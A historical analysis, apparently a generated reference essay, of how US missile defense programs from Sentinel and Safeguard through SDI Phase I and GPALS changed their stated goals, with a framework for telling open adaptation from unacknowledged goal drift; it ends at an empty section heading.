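# How ambitious defense technology programs survive by narrowing their goals: missile defense since 1983 and the comparison with AI

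## What missile defense must do, and how to describe a program's goal

Ballistic missile defense is the attempt to destroy a missile or its warhead after launch and before it reaches its target. The United States has pursued it since the end of the Second World War. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the cost since 1957 at about $400 billion in 2020 dollars. The Society, the main professional body of American physicists, found that no system had yet proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles.

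The best known of these programs began in March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan called for research that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) never reached that goal, but over the next four decades successive governments kept funding missile defense and gave it smaller or different tasks. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a far wider defense, since renamed Golden Dome. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) describes its aim as stopping ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". This report examines how a program outlives the goal that justified it, a question that also arises for AI research programs and the safety commitments of AI companies.

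In this report, *rescoping* means any change to a program's stated threat, mission or required performance while the program continues. *Narrowing* is rescoping that makes the goal easier to meet. Neither is a fault in itself. After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, for example, a program had little reason to keep preparing for a Soviet attack. *Adaptation* is rescoping that is open and justified. *Goal drift* is rescoping that nobody acknowledges, or that the stated reasons do not support.

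### The three phases of flight

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range of more than 5,500 kilometers. One launched from North Korea at Boston would travel about 11,000 kilometers in about 40 minutes. The American Physical Society divides the flight into three phases, and a defense faces a different problem in each.

The boost phase, when the missile's engines are burning, lasts three to five minutes. The exhaust is easy to see, and the warheads are still attached, so one hit stops all of them. But the defender has little time. An interceptor fired from land, sea or air must typically start within about 500 kilometers of the point of collision, fly at 5 kilometers a second or faster, and launch less than a minute after sensors detect the missile. Few safe places are that close to an enemy's launch sites. Interceptors in orbit don't need a nearby base, but they keep moving,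 so the defender needs many hundreds or even thousands of them to always have one within reach of a single missile.

The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which may leave time for a second shot. The present American system, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, tries to intercept warheads during this phase.

The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometers, and lasts a minute at most. Terminal-phase interceptors have to be close to whatever they protect, so they can cover a city, a command post or a field of missile silos, but not a continent.

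### Decoys and collisions

Midcourse gives the defender the most time but also the hardest problem, which is telling the warhead from everything else. The warhead is about a meter long and travels among spent rocket stages, insulation and other debris. An attacker can add balloons of aluminized plastic that look like a warhead to radar and infrared sensors. In space there is no air to slow the light balloons, so they follow the same path as the heavy warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon, or make every object look different so that no single appearance gives the warhead away. The interceptor's infrared sensor detects these objects only about a minute before impact, as points of light, and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

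A defender can wait for the atmosphere to strip away the light decoys, but that happens only in the final ten seconds or so. How serious this problem is depends on the attack. The Pentagon's test director judges that the present system can stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures. The American Physical Society, which quotes that judgment, expects the system to run out of interceptors against more missiles or better decoys. North Korea has not shown such decoys in tests of long-range missiles, though US intelligence agencies think it has probably developed some. The same program can therefore look adequate or hopeless, depending on the attack its managers specify.

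A missile defense must also destroy the warhead after finding it. American interceptors of the 1960s carried nuclear explosives because no guidance system could steer one object into another at such speeds. Neutrons from the blast would heat the attacking warhead enough to melt it, according to *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The blast also ionized the upper atmosphere and blinded the defender's radars. The alternative is *hit-to-kill*, destruction by collision alone. According to Bill Davis's *SDI and the Winds of Change*, the Army first achieved this against an ICBM warhead in a June 1984 flight test. The American Physical Society reports that the ground-based system has hit its target in 11 of 20 scripted tests since 1999. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target.

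A missile defense that is useful against a small attack can still allow a national catastrophe in a large one. Davis pointed out that when layers of defense are independent, the fractions of warheads they let through multiply. If each of two layers lets through 10 percent, the pair lets through 1 percent. Against ten warheads, there is about a one in ten chance that any gets through (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). Against 5,000, less than half of what the Soviet Union deployed at its Cold War peak, about 50 get through.

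The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. If the same decoy fools both, the second layer adds almost nothing. Davis wanted the second layer to work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys drop away, which is one way to make the layers' failures closer to independent.

### What the 1972 treaty limited

For thirty years an agreement with Moscow also limited the missile defenses the United States could lawfully build. The reasoning behind it came largely from Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. He argued that if the United States built a heavy defense, the Soviets would have a strong motive to add enough missiles to cancel it (speech reproduced in U.S. Department of Defense press release, 18 September 1967). He estimated that they could do so for about a quarter of what the defense cost, according to *Origins of the Strategic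 Defense Initiative* (Baucom 1989), the official history of SDI's background. The Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, at first rejected this argument, saying in 1967 that a defense might cost more than an offense but that its purpose was to save lives.

Five years later, in 1972, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Each side agreed not to defend its national territory, but could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometers and no more than 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. The parties also agreed not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Laboratory research and tests from fixed sites on land stayed legal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty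 at a Glance*.

Either side could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The United States left in 2002. Until then, any program meant to protect the whole country was working toward a system that it could not deploy without changing or leaving the treaty.

### Threat, mission, system, technology

Davis worked in strategic defense before Reagan's speech and watched SDI change course twice. The white paper, which bears a library date of February 1993, complains that officials denied both times that anything had changed. To show what had, Davis described a program in four parts:

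- **Threat:** whose missiles the defense must stop, how many there are, and what they are like.
- **Mission:** which class of targets the defense protects, and how effective it must be.
- **System:** what kind of defense will do this, in which phases of flight, and from what components.
- **Technology:** how mature those components are.

Davis called threat and mission the *objectives*, and system and technology the *means*. Objectives and means can change independently. A government can name a new enemy, choose something else to protect, or accept a lower rate of interception without changing any of its radars or rockets. The program will then look unchanged to people who follow only the hardware, but may seem new to those who hear only the speeches.

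Davis's paper proposes a ground-based defense and an end to the space weapons favored under SDI, and its history of the program leads toward that proposal. The four-part description does not depend on the proposal, however, and it works well on an earlier program that is not part of Davis's dispute. But it records only what officials said a system was for, which may not be why they bought it.

### Sentinel becomes Safeguard

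By 1967 the Army had components ready to build. *Sentinel-Safeguard* (U.S. Army Center of Military History, 1973) lists five: a long-range radar, a second radar at each missile site, the long-range Spartan interceptor, the short-range Sprint, and a data-processing system. Both interceptors carried nuclear warheads. McNamara had refused for years to deploy any of it. But Congress and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing for a system, an election was coming, and in June 1967 China exploded a hydrogen bomb.

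McNamara gave way in a September speech. He spent most of it explaining why a defense against the Soviet Union would not work, but near the end he cited "marginal grounds" for a thin defense against China. Baucom recounts that twenty years later McNamara wanted to strike that part from the record and said he had included it only because of political pressure.

The system was named Sentinel. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a history by Congress's auditors, says it was meant to protect cities from a future Chinese attack or an accidental Soviet launch, from 17 sites. Officials knew from the start that the same equipment could serve other purposes. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* had estimated the cost of a limited deployment at about $4 billion. By McNamara's estimate, it could hold American deaths from a Chinese attack below two million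 if China had 75 missiles, and possibly to zero if China had no more than 25. It could also save 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles, the American ICBMs, from a heavy Soviet attack, and would give very good protection against accidental launches. In August 1967, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* reminded Johnson that the "Chinese-oriented" system would protect Minuteman too.

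Residents of Seattle, Chicago and other cities that Sentinel was meant to protect did not want nuclear-armed rockets nearby, and scientists warned that the sites would draw Soviet fire. In February 1969 the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, halted work. His deputy, David Packard, gave President Richard Nixon four options: a thick defense of 25 cities, the existing thin one, no defense, or what Baucom describes as essentially the Sentinel system moved to protect ICBM fields. Nixon chose the last option. The announcement came on 14 March, and by the end of the month the program had been renamed Safeguard. The Army transferred $861.4 million of Sentinel money to it.

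In Davis's terms, the leading threat changed from a small Chinese force to a large Soviet one, and the protected targets from cities to silos. The system and the technology stayed largely the same. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, calls the technical difference between Sentinel and Safeguard "slight".

It is debatable whether the goal changed. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, holds that the missions of the two systems were "essentially the same". They did overlap, since Sentinel's planners had counted on some silo defense and Safeguard kept China and accidental launches among its objectives. But Safeguard put silos first, and that priority determined the order of the sites. The first two were beside Minuteman missile fields in North Dakota and Montana. Only the North Dakota site went into service, so the defense the country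 got was one for missile silos.

Safeguard's new goal was plainly easier in one respect. A silo defense can let some warheads through and still succeed if enough missiles survive to strike back, whereas a city defense fails if even one gets through. Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the government that defending hardened points was much easier than defending an area. But Safeguard also faced a larger threat than before, because the attacker was now the Soviet Union. As opponents in the Senate said at the time, the Soviets could add missiles or attack the vulnerable radars.

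The program's supporters disagreed about its purpose. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that some wanted only to protect U.S. missiles, while others saw the plan as a first step toward defending cities against the Soviet Union. In the July 1969 debate, Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee accused the program's defenders of changing their justification from protecting the deterrent to strengthening Nixon's hand in arms talks. Senator John Stennis replied that both reasons were valid. They may have been, but a bargaining chip needs no particular interception rate, so the second reason could not be tested the way the first could. In August the Senate split 50 to 50, and the vice president's vote saved the program.

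The North Dakota site became fully operational in the autumn of 1975 (GAO says October; Spinardi gives 28 September) and shut four months later. According to GAO, it was too expensive to run against Soviet missiles that by then carried several warheads each. Spinardi estimates that Safeguard had consumed over $30 billion in 2010 dollars, and takes its end as evidence against the common belief that a weapon, once deployed, gains unstoppable momentum. A new goal had kept Safeguard going for about seven years before Congress closed it.

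### The goals from 1967 to 2026

The table gives each later goal in one line. The years between 2002 and 2025 take up little room because Trachtenberg (2025) finds in *Defending America* that policy was "relatively consistent" from one administration to the next after the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

| Date | Program or decision | Stated goal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Sentinel | Protect cities from a small Chinese attack or an accidental Soviet launch | GAO |
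| 1969 | Safeguard | Protect missile silos from a Soviet attack; China and accidents second | U.S. Army Center of Military History |
| 1983 | SDI | Eliminate the threat from strategic nuclear missiles | GAO |
| 1987 | SDI, Phase I | Destroy fewer than half the warheads in a Soviet first wave | Davis |
| 1991 | Global Protection Against Limited Strikes | Stop limited strikes from any source on the US, its forces and its allies | GAO |
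| 1993 | Ballistic Missile Defense Organization | Defend troops and allies abroad first, US territory second | GAO |
| 1999 | National Missile Defense Act | Defend US territory against a limited attack | American Physical Society |
| 2002 | Ground-based Midcourse Defense | Stop an undefined number of missiles from states such as North Korea and Iran | CSIS |
| 2016 | Act of Congress | The same task, without the word "limited" | American Physical Society |
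| 2025–26 | Golden Dome, as ordered in January 2025 | Stop missiles of every main type from major powers and rogue states | Moric |

### Five questions for a changed goal

The five questions below test whether a changed goal was adaptation or drift, which a list of changes cannot show. The test is original to this reference. The first question is whether anyone acknowledged the change, and the second is whether the reasons justify it. The other three concern evidence that people took the new goal seriously. Safeguard is the trial case.

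1. **Was the change announced?** Nixon announced it in public, gave the system a new name and sent it to Congress for a fight. On this point Safeguard does better than SDI did, if Davis is right about the denials.

2. **Do its reasons hold apart from the program's difficulties?** A good reason would persuade someone who did not know the program was in trouble. The growth of Soviet missile forces was such a reason, and it weighed with Nixon. But moving the sites also removed the protesters' main grievance, and Kissinger wrote that Laird had halted Sentinel to "pull the teeth of public criticism". The answer is mixed.

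3. **Was the design worked out afresh from the new goal?** Mostly it was not. The Army reviewed the design after Nixon had chosen the purpose, and kept the components. In 1971 the Pentagon started a separate project to make Safeguard better at defending hardened military targets, which suggests that the inherited equipment did not suit the job very well.

4. **Was the old goal's failure recorded?** Without a record, a later government can revive the goal as though nobody had tried it. Nixon kept defense against China on the list as a lesser objective, so there was no failure to write down. It lapsed when the treaty and its protocol left the country with one site.

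5. **Can the new goal fail?** Some goals are so loose that any result satisfies them. Safeguard's was not. It had to protect silos from Soviet missiles at a tolerable cost, and once those missiles carried several warheads each, Congress could see that it no longer did.

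## Lowering the required performance: the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1990

After Safeguard closed in 1976, the Pentagon continued missile defense research but, according to GAO, had no plans to develop a deployable system. Reagan changed this on 23 March 1983, in a televised speech that was mostly about the defense budget. He warned that further deep cuts would seriously endanger the nation's security, then called for a research program with the "ultimate goal of eliminating the threat posed by strategic nuclear missiles" (reprinted in *From the Archive*, 2023).

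Reagan gave no interception rate and no date. Davis recalls that people took the goal to mean a near-perfect defense against thousands of Soviet missiles, and that few in the field, if any, knew how to build one. Four years later the program got its first numerical requirement, which by Davis's account was to destroy less than half of the warheads in the first wave of a Soviet attack.

### The Fletcher study and the case for layers

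Reagan ordered two studies. One considered what defenses would mean for strategy and arms control. The other, under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, assessed the available technology and whether the president's goal was feasible.

Davis infers from the Fletcher panel's findings that the defense would have needed three or four layers, continuous tracking of every object from launch onward, and directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams, which strike at or near the speed of light). The panel expected the computers and communications linking the layers to be a major challenge. It also concluded that the X-ray laser, which would be powered by a nuclear explosion, would be relatively ineffective even if scientists perfected it. By some accounts, that laser had prompted Reagan's announcement.

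Adding layers can make up for mediocre performance in each one. If three independent layers each stop 80 percent of the warheads that reach them, the share that gets through is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. On average, 40 of 5,000 warheads would get through, or 1.6 of 200. The chance that none gets through is 0.992 raised to the power of the number of warheads, which is about 96 percent for five warheads, about 20 percent for 200, and effectively zero for 5,000.

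Suppose one decoy can fool every layer, giving each warhead a one-in-five chance of going unrecognized by all the sensors, and each layer destroys every warhead it recognizes. In a test, any single layer would still stop 80 percent of the warheads. But the three layers together would also stop only 80 percent, because the second and third would miss the same warheads as the first. The leakage would be 0.2, which is 25 times the 0.008 expected if the layers failed independently.

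Even a much weaker decoy lets many more warheads through. If it hides only one warhead in twenty, and the layers work independently against the rest, the share that gets through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576, about seven times the original 0.008. Each table entry gives the average number of warheads that get through, followed by the chance that none does.

| Warheads in the attack | Independent layers | Decoy hides 1 in 20 from every layer | Decoy hides 1 in 5 from every layer |
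|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40 (about 0%) | 288 (about 0%) | 1,000 (about 0%) |
| 200 | 1.6 (20%) | 11.5 (about 0%) | 40 (about 0%) |
| 5 | 0.04 (96%) | 0.29 (74%) | 1 (33%) |

Throughout the decade, it was unclear whether anyone could build sensors that decoys would not fool. The Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Defenses* (1989) warned that the problem of picking out warheads in space might never go away, since each technical solution was likely to meet a countermeasure. Software was another weakness the layers would share. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical matters, studied the program in 1987 and 1988. It saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. OTA defined such a failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance.

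A boost-phase layer strikes a missile before it releases its decoys, and can stop several warheads with one hit. The plans of the early 1980s depended on this layer for both reasons.

### Waiting for lasers and particle beams

According to Davis, the technical consensus was that only directed-energy weapons in space could thin out a massive attack during the boost phase. The Army had been investigating several kinds of these weapons for years before Reagan's speech. SDI gave them far more money, and this funding was accompanied by what Davis calls "extravagant claims" about how soon they would be ready.

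In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society reported that most of the crucial components of these weapons had to improve by several orders of magnitude to meet the needs of a missile defense. Chemical lasers, for instance, needed at least a hundred times the power they had so far reached with an acceptable beam. The group left open whether such weapons could work and survive, and estimated that learning enough to make an informed decision would take ten years or more of intensive research.

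OTA's timetable was similar. If Congress provided more money than it had so far, SDI might find out by the mid-to-late 1990s whether beam weapons were feasible to deploy between 2005 and 2015. OTA called even those dates very optimistic.

The alternative to beam weapons was hit-to-kill weapons, which destroy a missile by colliding with it. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom 2004) reports that beam weapons were already beginning to look immature and costly when the SDI Organization opened in 1984. By Baucom's account, the program turned toward hit-to-kill weapons after the Army's successful test that June and a further experiment in space in September 1986. But the Congressional Budget Office found that beam weapons received much more money than hit-to-kill weapons for the first few years, and that the program reversed this priority only when it began preparing for an early deployment.

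### Nitze's criteria

Before it had chosen a weapon, the administration set conditions for deploying one. Paul Nitze, a senior arms-control adviser to Reagan, presented them in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. A defense had to be militarily effective and survivable, meaning it could keep working while under attack. It also had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding to the defense would cost less than adding the offense needed to beat it.

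To see how the cost test works, suppose the Soviet Union can add one warhead for $10 million. If the United States can counter that warhead for $8 million, an arms race costs the Soviets more than it costs the United States. If countering it costs $40 million, the Soviets can overwhelm any defense while spending less than the United States. The second case matches Robert McNamara's estimate from the 1960s. According to *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Hildreth 1988), in November 1985 Congress made both survivability and cost-effectiveness at the margin legal conditions for deployment.

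One critic, in an article released by the Reagan Library (2025), argued that these standards would rule out any space-based deployment for the next decade. But officials also had looser versions. An administration statement of the requirements, also released by the Reagan Library (2025), defines an effective defense as one that destroys enough of the attacking force to deny the aggressor confidence of success. It treats a defense as cost-effective if the Soviets would find it "too costly economically, too difficult technically", or too unattractive to keep up the contest. Because any one of these conditions is enough, a defense could meet the standard based on a guess about Soviet decisions rather than a comparison of costs that an auditor could check.

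The same loosening appears in the National Security Council staff's talking points for a White House meeting in February 1987, included in the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987). They describe cost-effectiveness as "far more than an economic consideration," meaning that the Soviets should not be able to defeat the system easily just by building more missiles. A year later, Hildreth found that nobody had settled whether the first stage of the defense had to pass the cost test by itself or only as part of a larger future system.

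### The Phase I requirement

That first stage was called Phase I. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, worked out the concept with advisers in the autumn of 1986 and briefed Reagan on 17 December. As OTA describes the design, a few hundred satellites would each carry about ten small rockets to strike missiles during and just after the boost phase. Thousands of ground-based interceptors would then attack the surviving warheads late in midcourse. Lasers and particle beams would come only in later phases.

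At the February 1987 meeting, Weinberger compared the plan to building a house, with Phase I as the foundation. He suggested that an initial deployment might have 60 of the carrier satellites, or "garages", and destroy about 2,000 weapons. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported building in phases but thought it was too early to decide whether to deploy anything in 1993, the date Weinberger had in mind. George Shultz, the secretary of state, did not want to start Phase I without knowing what would follow it.

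The Joint Chiefs set the requirement that summer in a memo to SDI's director, General James Abrahamson, which Baucom dates to 23 June. *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Crowe)* starts from an intelligence forecast for 1996, which assumed a Soviet first strike of about 8,500 warheads, with about 4,700 in the first wave. At least 2,500 of those would arrive on the SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile. The requirement covered only the first wave and left out the remaining 3,800 or so warheads.

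The government still withholds the paragraphs that contain the percentages. Davis's figure of less than half of the first wave is the best available from someone who worked in the field. In 1988 supporters of SDI put the minimum at 30 percent of a massive strike, which is consistent with Davis's figure. Of the 4,700 warheads, about 2,350 would get through if Phase I stopped half, and about 3,300 if it stopped 30 percent. Three independent layers that each stopped 80 percent of the warheads reaching them would have let through fewer than 40.

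A defense that lets through thousands of warheads cannot protect a population. Crowe instead required Phase I, together with American offensive forces, to create enough uncertainty "in the Soviet war-planner's mind to dissuade him from attack". He also asked for near-perfect protection against small attacks, such as an accidental launch. GAO lists the objectives of Phase I as preventing a Soviet first strike from achieving its aims, blunting later strikes, complicating Soviet choices and defeating limited attacks.

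### How a leaky defense could disrupt an attack

The new purpose had a plausible rationale. A planner who wants to disarm the United States assigns a certain number of warheads to each missile silo and command post. The orbiting interceptors would destroy some missiles at random, leaving unpredictable gaps in the plan. The ground-based layer would then determine where the remaining warheads were heading and defend the targets it could save with the fewest interceptors. SDI officials called this *adaptive preferential defense*.

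OTA gives an example in which 2,000 warheads are heading for 1,000 targets. Five hundred targets face one warhead each, and the other 500 face three each. The defender has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If the interceptors go after warheads at random, each warhead has an even chance of getting through. Half of the lightly attacked targets then survive, along with one in eight of the others, for a total of about 312. If the defender instead covers the 500 lightly attacked targets first, the remaining 500 interceptors can save another 166 targets at three apiece. In total, 666 targets survive, more than twice as many, with the same number of interceptors used and warheads destroyed.

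As with Safeguard, this suits silos better than cities. A city has so many aim points that defending a third or half of them would probably not save it. The method also assumes that the defender can tell warheads from decoys and predict where each warhead will land. Warheads that maneuver during re-entry would make those predictions unreliable.

OTA thought that Phase I might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of Soviet ICBM warheads if the Soviets used realistic countermeasures. It also reported doubts about whether adding to Soviet planners' uncertainty was worth the cost. Those planners already had to allow for the failure of some of their own missiles, and the United States could complicate their plans more cheaply by making its missiles mobile. If the Soviets built a similar defense, American planners would face the same uncertainty.

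In practice Phase I had much the same purpose as Safeguard. Hildreth reported in March 1988 that the administration's main objective was to ensure that an effective retaliatory force survived. Officials said the system would also give the population some protection.

Officials had not always put it that way. Weinberger told the February 1987 meeting that he was "not interested in a point defense" and that Phase I had to defend an area. Davis recalls senior officials denying that the mission was to protect military targets and saying that the system would kill warheads wherever they were aimed. He suspected they wanted to avoid seeming to give up Reagan's goal. The denial was awkward because it hid the one thing Phase I might do fairly well and drew attention to how badly it would protect cities.

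### Davis's charge and the official reply

Davis made the broader accusation that by 1987 the program had adopted a modest intermediate goal because the technology proved too difficult, and that officials denied this was a change. He thought the apparent motive was to answer complaints in Congress that SDI had nothing to show for its money.

Officials replied that Phase I was a step toward the original goal. In its April 1987 report to Congress, the SDI Organization said it had "maintained the same goal" from the beginning. Abrahamson went further, telling OTA that neither the organization nor Reagan had ever embraced the goal of a leakproof shield against an unlimited Soviet threat.

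There is decent evidence that the reply was not just for the public. In a secret memo, Crowe called Phase I "a first step" and kept a "thoroughly effective defense" as the long-term objective. Weinberger told the closed White House meeting that the idea was to continue beyond Phase I and make ballistic missiles obsolete. However, Reagan was at the meeting, so Weinberger had a reason to put it that way.

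The reply depended on a second step following the first, but Hildreth found that no follow-on to Phase I had been defined. The beam weapons it would probably need were losing priority to hit-to-kill interceptors. OTA noted that committing to Phase I before anyone had shown the later phases to be feasible made sense only if one believed the remaining problems would be solved, accepted a temporary defense that would grow weaker as Soviet forces improved, or expected the Soviets to join in cutting offensive missiles. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the government's arms-control agency, argued at the February meeting that Phase I had to be good for the country on its own merits.

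The change also had little to do with the Soviet threat, since the intelligence forecast for 1996 still assumed a huge Soviet force. The pressure came from immature beam weapons and from politics. A staff paper written for Reagan before the February meeting warned that the next Congress or president could kill SDI unless the administration "institutionalized" it. The paper was mainly about how to interpret the ABM Treaty, but it recommended favoring "actions which can protect SDI", even risky ones. This fits Davis's account of the motive, although it does not prove that the same reasoning led to Phase I.

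Phase I therefore narrowed the program's goal, and the administration acknowledged this only in part. It announced the new design and the plan to build in phases, and Hildreth, writing for Congress, described "changes in program direction and purpose". But the number that would have shown how far the standard had fallen was secret, and officials said the goal was the same. There was a sound technical reason to give up on beam weapons in the near term, but a defense that stopped less than half of a first wave was not a version of what Reagan had promised.

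Davis also argued that the smaller goal no longer required weapons in space, since ground-based interceptors alone could meet the required effectiveness for less money. Hildreth reports that the administration considered a ground-only design but rejected it because the chosen design best satisfied the Joint Chiefs. Crowe's memo helps explain the disagreement because, besides setting the secret percentages, it called for the system to destroy as many warheads as possible during and just after the boost phase, which interceptors based in the United States could not do. Davis may therefore have been right about the percentages but described a system that did not meet the requirement as written.

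### From $145.7 billion to $55.3 billion

Weinberger approved Phase I for the demonstration stage of the Pentagon's acquisition process in September 1987. Its estimated cost that June had been $145.7 billion. According to GAO, the estimate fell to $115.4 billion in June 1988, $69.1 billion in September 1988 and $55.3 billion by November 1989, a drop of 62 percent in less than two and a half years. GAO attributes the drop to successive redesigns, smaller quantities, lower support costs and changes in the cost-estimating models. Because a new model can lower the estimate without any change to the satellites, these figures do not show how much cheaper the hardware had become.

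The steepest fall, $46.3 billion, came in the summer of 1988. Baucom cites a trade newsletter's report that the SDI Organization saved about $40 billion by moving most of the sensing and fire control from the interceptors' carriers to a separate set of tracking satellites. An Air Force review that autumn found more savings. New data suggested that the interceptors could fly twice as long and 25 percent faster, so each carrier could cover more space. The planners cut the number of carriers by more than half, and the projected cost of the orbiting interceptor layer fell by 66 percent to $18 billion. The two savings probably overlap, since both involve simpler carriers.

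The cheaper design was less likely to survive an attack because it relied on only 18 tracking satellites, which Abrahamson's successor, General George Monahan, called "fat, juicy targets". The last reduction, to $55.3 billion, came from replacing the carriers with Brilliant Pebbles, small interceptors that would orbit individually and do their own sensing. Officials maintained that this would save $14 billion with no loss of effectiveness.

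Congress had the impression that costs were rising instead. In April 1988 a Senate subcommittee asked Abrahamson why Phase I now cost $75 billion to $100 billion, when earlier figures had been $40 billion to $60 billion. A month before, Hildreth had given the SDI Organization's range as $75 billion to $150 billion, on the assumption that a planned new rocket would make launches cheaper. The same estimate could also vary with how inflation was treated. The Congressional Budget Office explained that $69.1 billion in 1988 dollars was $74 billion in 1990 dollars, and about $89 billion with future inflation included. As of June 1989, the administration had made no estimate for the later phases, on which Reagan's original goal depended.

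## Changing the enemy: from a Soviet attack to rogue states, 1990 to 2002

Phase I lowered what SDI had to achieve against the Soviet Union. President George H. W. Bush then changed whose missiles it had to stop. In his State of the Union address on 29 January 1991, he said he had told the Pentagon to refocus SDI on "protection from limited ballistic missile strikes, whatever their source". The new mission, called Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS), covered accidental launches, unauthorized launches by officers, and deliberate attacks by countries with only a few missiles.

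### Where GPALS came from

In the spring of 1988 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already suggested starting with a limited defense of 100 interceptors, the most the ABM Treaty allowed. The same year Senator Sam Nunn proposed an Accidental Launch Protection System of that size at the old Safeguard site in North Dakota. CSIS estimated that it might have stopped one or two Soviet ICBMs with multiple warheads but would have been little use against submarine-launched missiles. The Senate refused to fund the system in 1990.

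Henry Cooper, a former arms-control negotiator, led an independent review of SDI for the Bush administration and finished it in the spring of 1990. According to GAO, the review endorsed Brilliant Pebbles, the small orbiting interceptors, and recommended closer attention to the spread of ballistic missiles. CSIS reports that Cooper wanted a defense against up to 200 warheads, about what a single rogue submarine might fire. He became SDI's director in July. Pentagon staff studied the limited mission through that spring and summer, and Bush received a briefing on it on 3 January 1991.

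According to the SDI Organization's 1991 fact sheet *The President's New Focus for SDI*, the new defense had to deal with "up to a few hundred warheads". Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that supported SDI, gave the figure as 200. Two hundred warheads is about 4 percent of the 4,700 that Phase I was supposed to face in the first wave.

GPALS was designed for a much smaller attack than Phase I but had to perform better, so it was not a simple case of narrowing. Phase I could let half the first wave through and still succeed. GPALS had to give near-perfect protection, which GAO noted put new demands on the design even though the threat was easier in other ways. To have an even chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of 200, a defense has to stop each one with a probability of about 99.65 percent.

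GPALS did need less hardware. Spring (1991), in *For Strategic Defense*, reported that it cut the orbiting interceptors from more than 4,000 to 1,000 and the ground-based ones from 1,600 to 800. The cost fell proportionally less, from $53 billion to $41 billion in 1988 dollars, probably partly because GPALS also included *theater* defenses, which protect troops and allies abroad from shorter-range missiles. SDIO estimated that these would account for $10 billion of a $46 billion total in 1991 dollars.

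Bill Davis's complaint that officials denied any change of goal fits the documents on GPALS less well than those on Phase I. The fact sheet opens with the question of how GPALS differs from Phase I. SDIO's *1991 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1991) called the two concepts "significantly different", because Phase I was meant to deter a massive attack and GPALS to protect against a small one. But officials did not have to say whether Phase I would have worked, because they also kept the old goal. They described the broader objectives of Phase I as still valid, and General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, kept its requirement as a long-term aim.

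Officials had some evidence for the risk of accidental and unauthorized launches. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, had said on television in December 1990 that the country was "already in a state of chaos". His former foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had warned that a social explosion could reach the nuclear stockpiles. But SDIO conceded that the effect of this instability on the chance of a launch was unknown.

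The evidence for an attack by a developing country was weaker. Officials expected at least 24 developing countries to have ballistic missiles by 2000 but acknowledged that the danger was still regional. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney predicted that within the decade several of them could have missiles capable of reaching the continental United States. In July 1993 GAO listed only seven foreign countries with missiles that might reach the United States: China, France, Britain, and four former Soviet republics.

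### Scuds and Patriots

Iraq fired its first Scud missiles at Israel on 18 January 1991, two weeks after Bush's briefing on GPALS. The Gulf War therefore cannot have produced the new mission, though it made the mission much easier to win support for. CSIS cites reports of 42 Scuds fired at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states. One hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 27 American soldiers.

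The Army defended against Iraq's Scuds with Patriot, an antiaircraft missile that it had adapted for use against ballistic missiles. Commanders at first believed that Patriots had intercepted many of the Scuds, but those Scuds may have broken up on their own as they re-entered the atmosphere, perhaps because Iraq had modified them badly to extend their range. In February Bush visited a plant owned by Raytheon, which made the missile, and thanked God for the Patriot. Spring was writing by April that no member of Congress could risk being seen as opposed to missile defense, and that the war had settled whether the technology worked.

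The Gulf War could not have shown whether GPALS would work, even if every Patriot had hit its target. By Spring's own account, one Patriot could defend only about 40 square miles against short-range missiles. GPALS would have had to find ICBM warheads among decoys in space and protect a continent. The war was better evidence about deterrence, since Iraq fired at Israel despite the risk of retaliation.

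SDIO also concluded from the war that defenses can be very important "even if they cost more than missiles they defend against". This nearly reverses Paul Nitze's 1985 test, which required extra defense to cost less than extra offense. A reasonable argument for relaxing the test is that Nitze had an arms race with a superpower in mind, while a poor country with a few dozen missiles cannot keep up for long, and the United States can afford to pay more per shot. Changing the enemy weakened the case for a requirement that SDI had never clearly met.

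In a statement on 22 March 1991, Bush blamed the pace of research on Congress's unwillingness to pay for it. He said he had refocused the program, now called GPALS, in response to congressional leaders and the changing strategic environment. His complaint about money was accurate, since GAO calculated that from 1985 to 1993 Congress appropriated on average 29 percent less than administrations requested.

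### Congress and Aspin change the order

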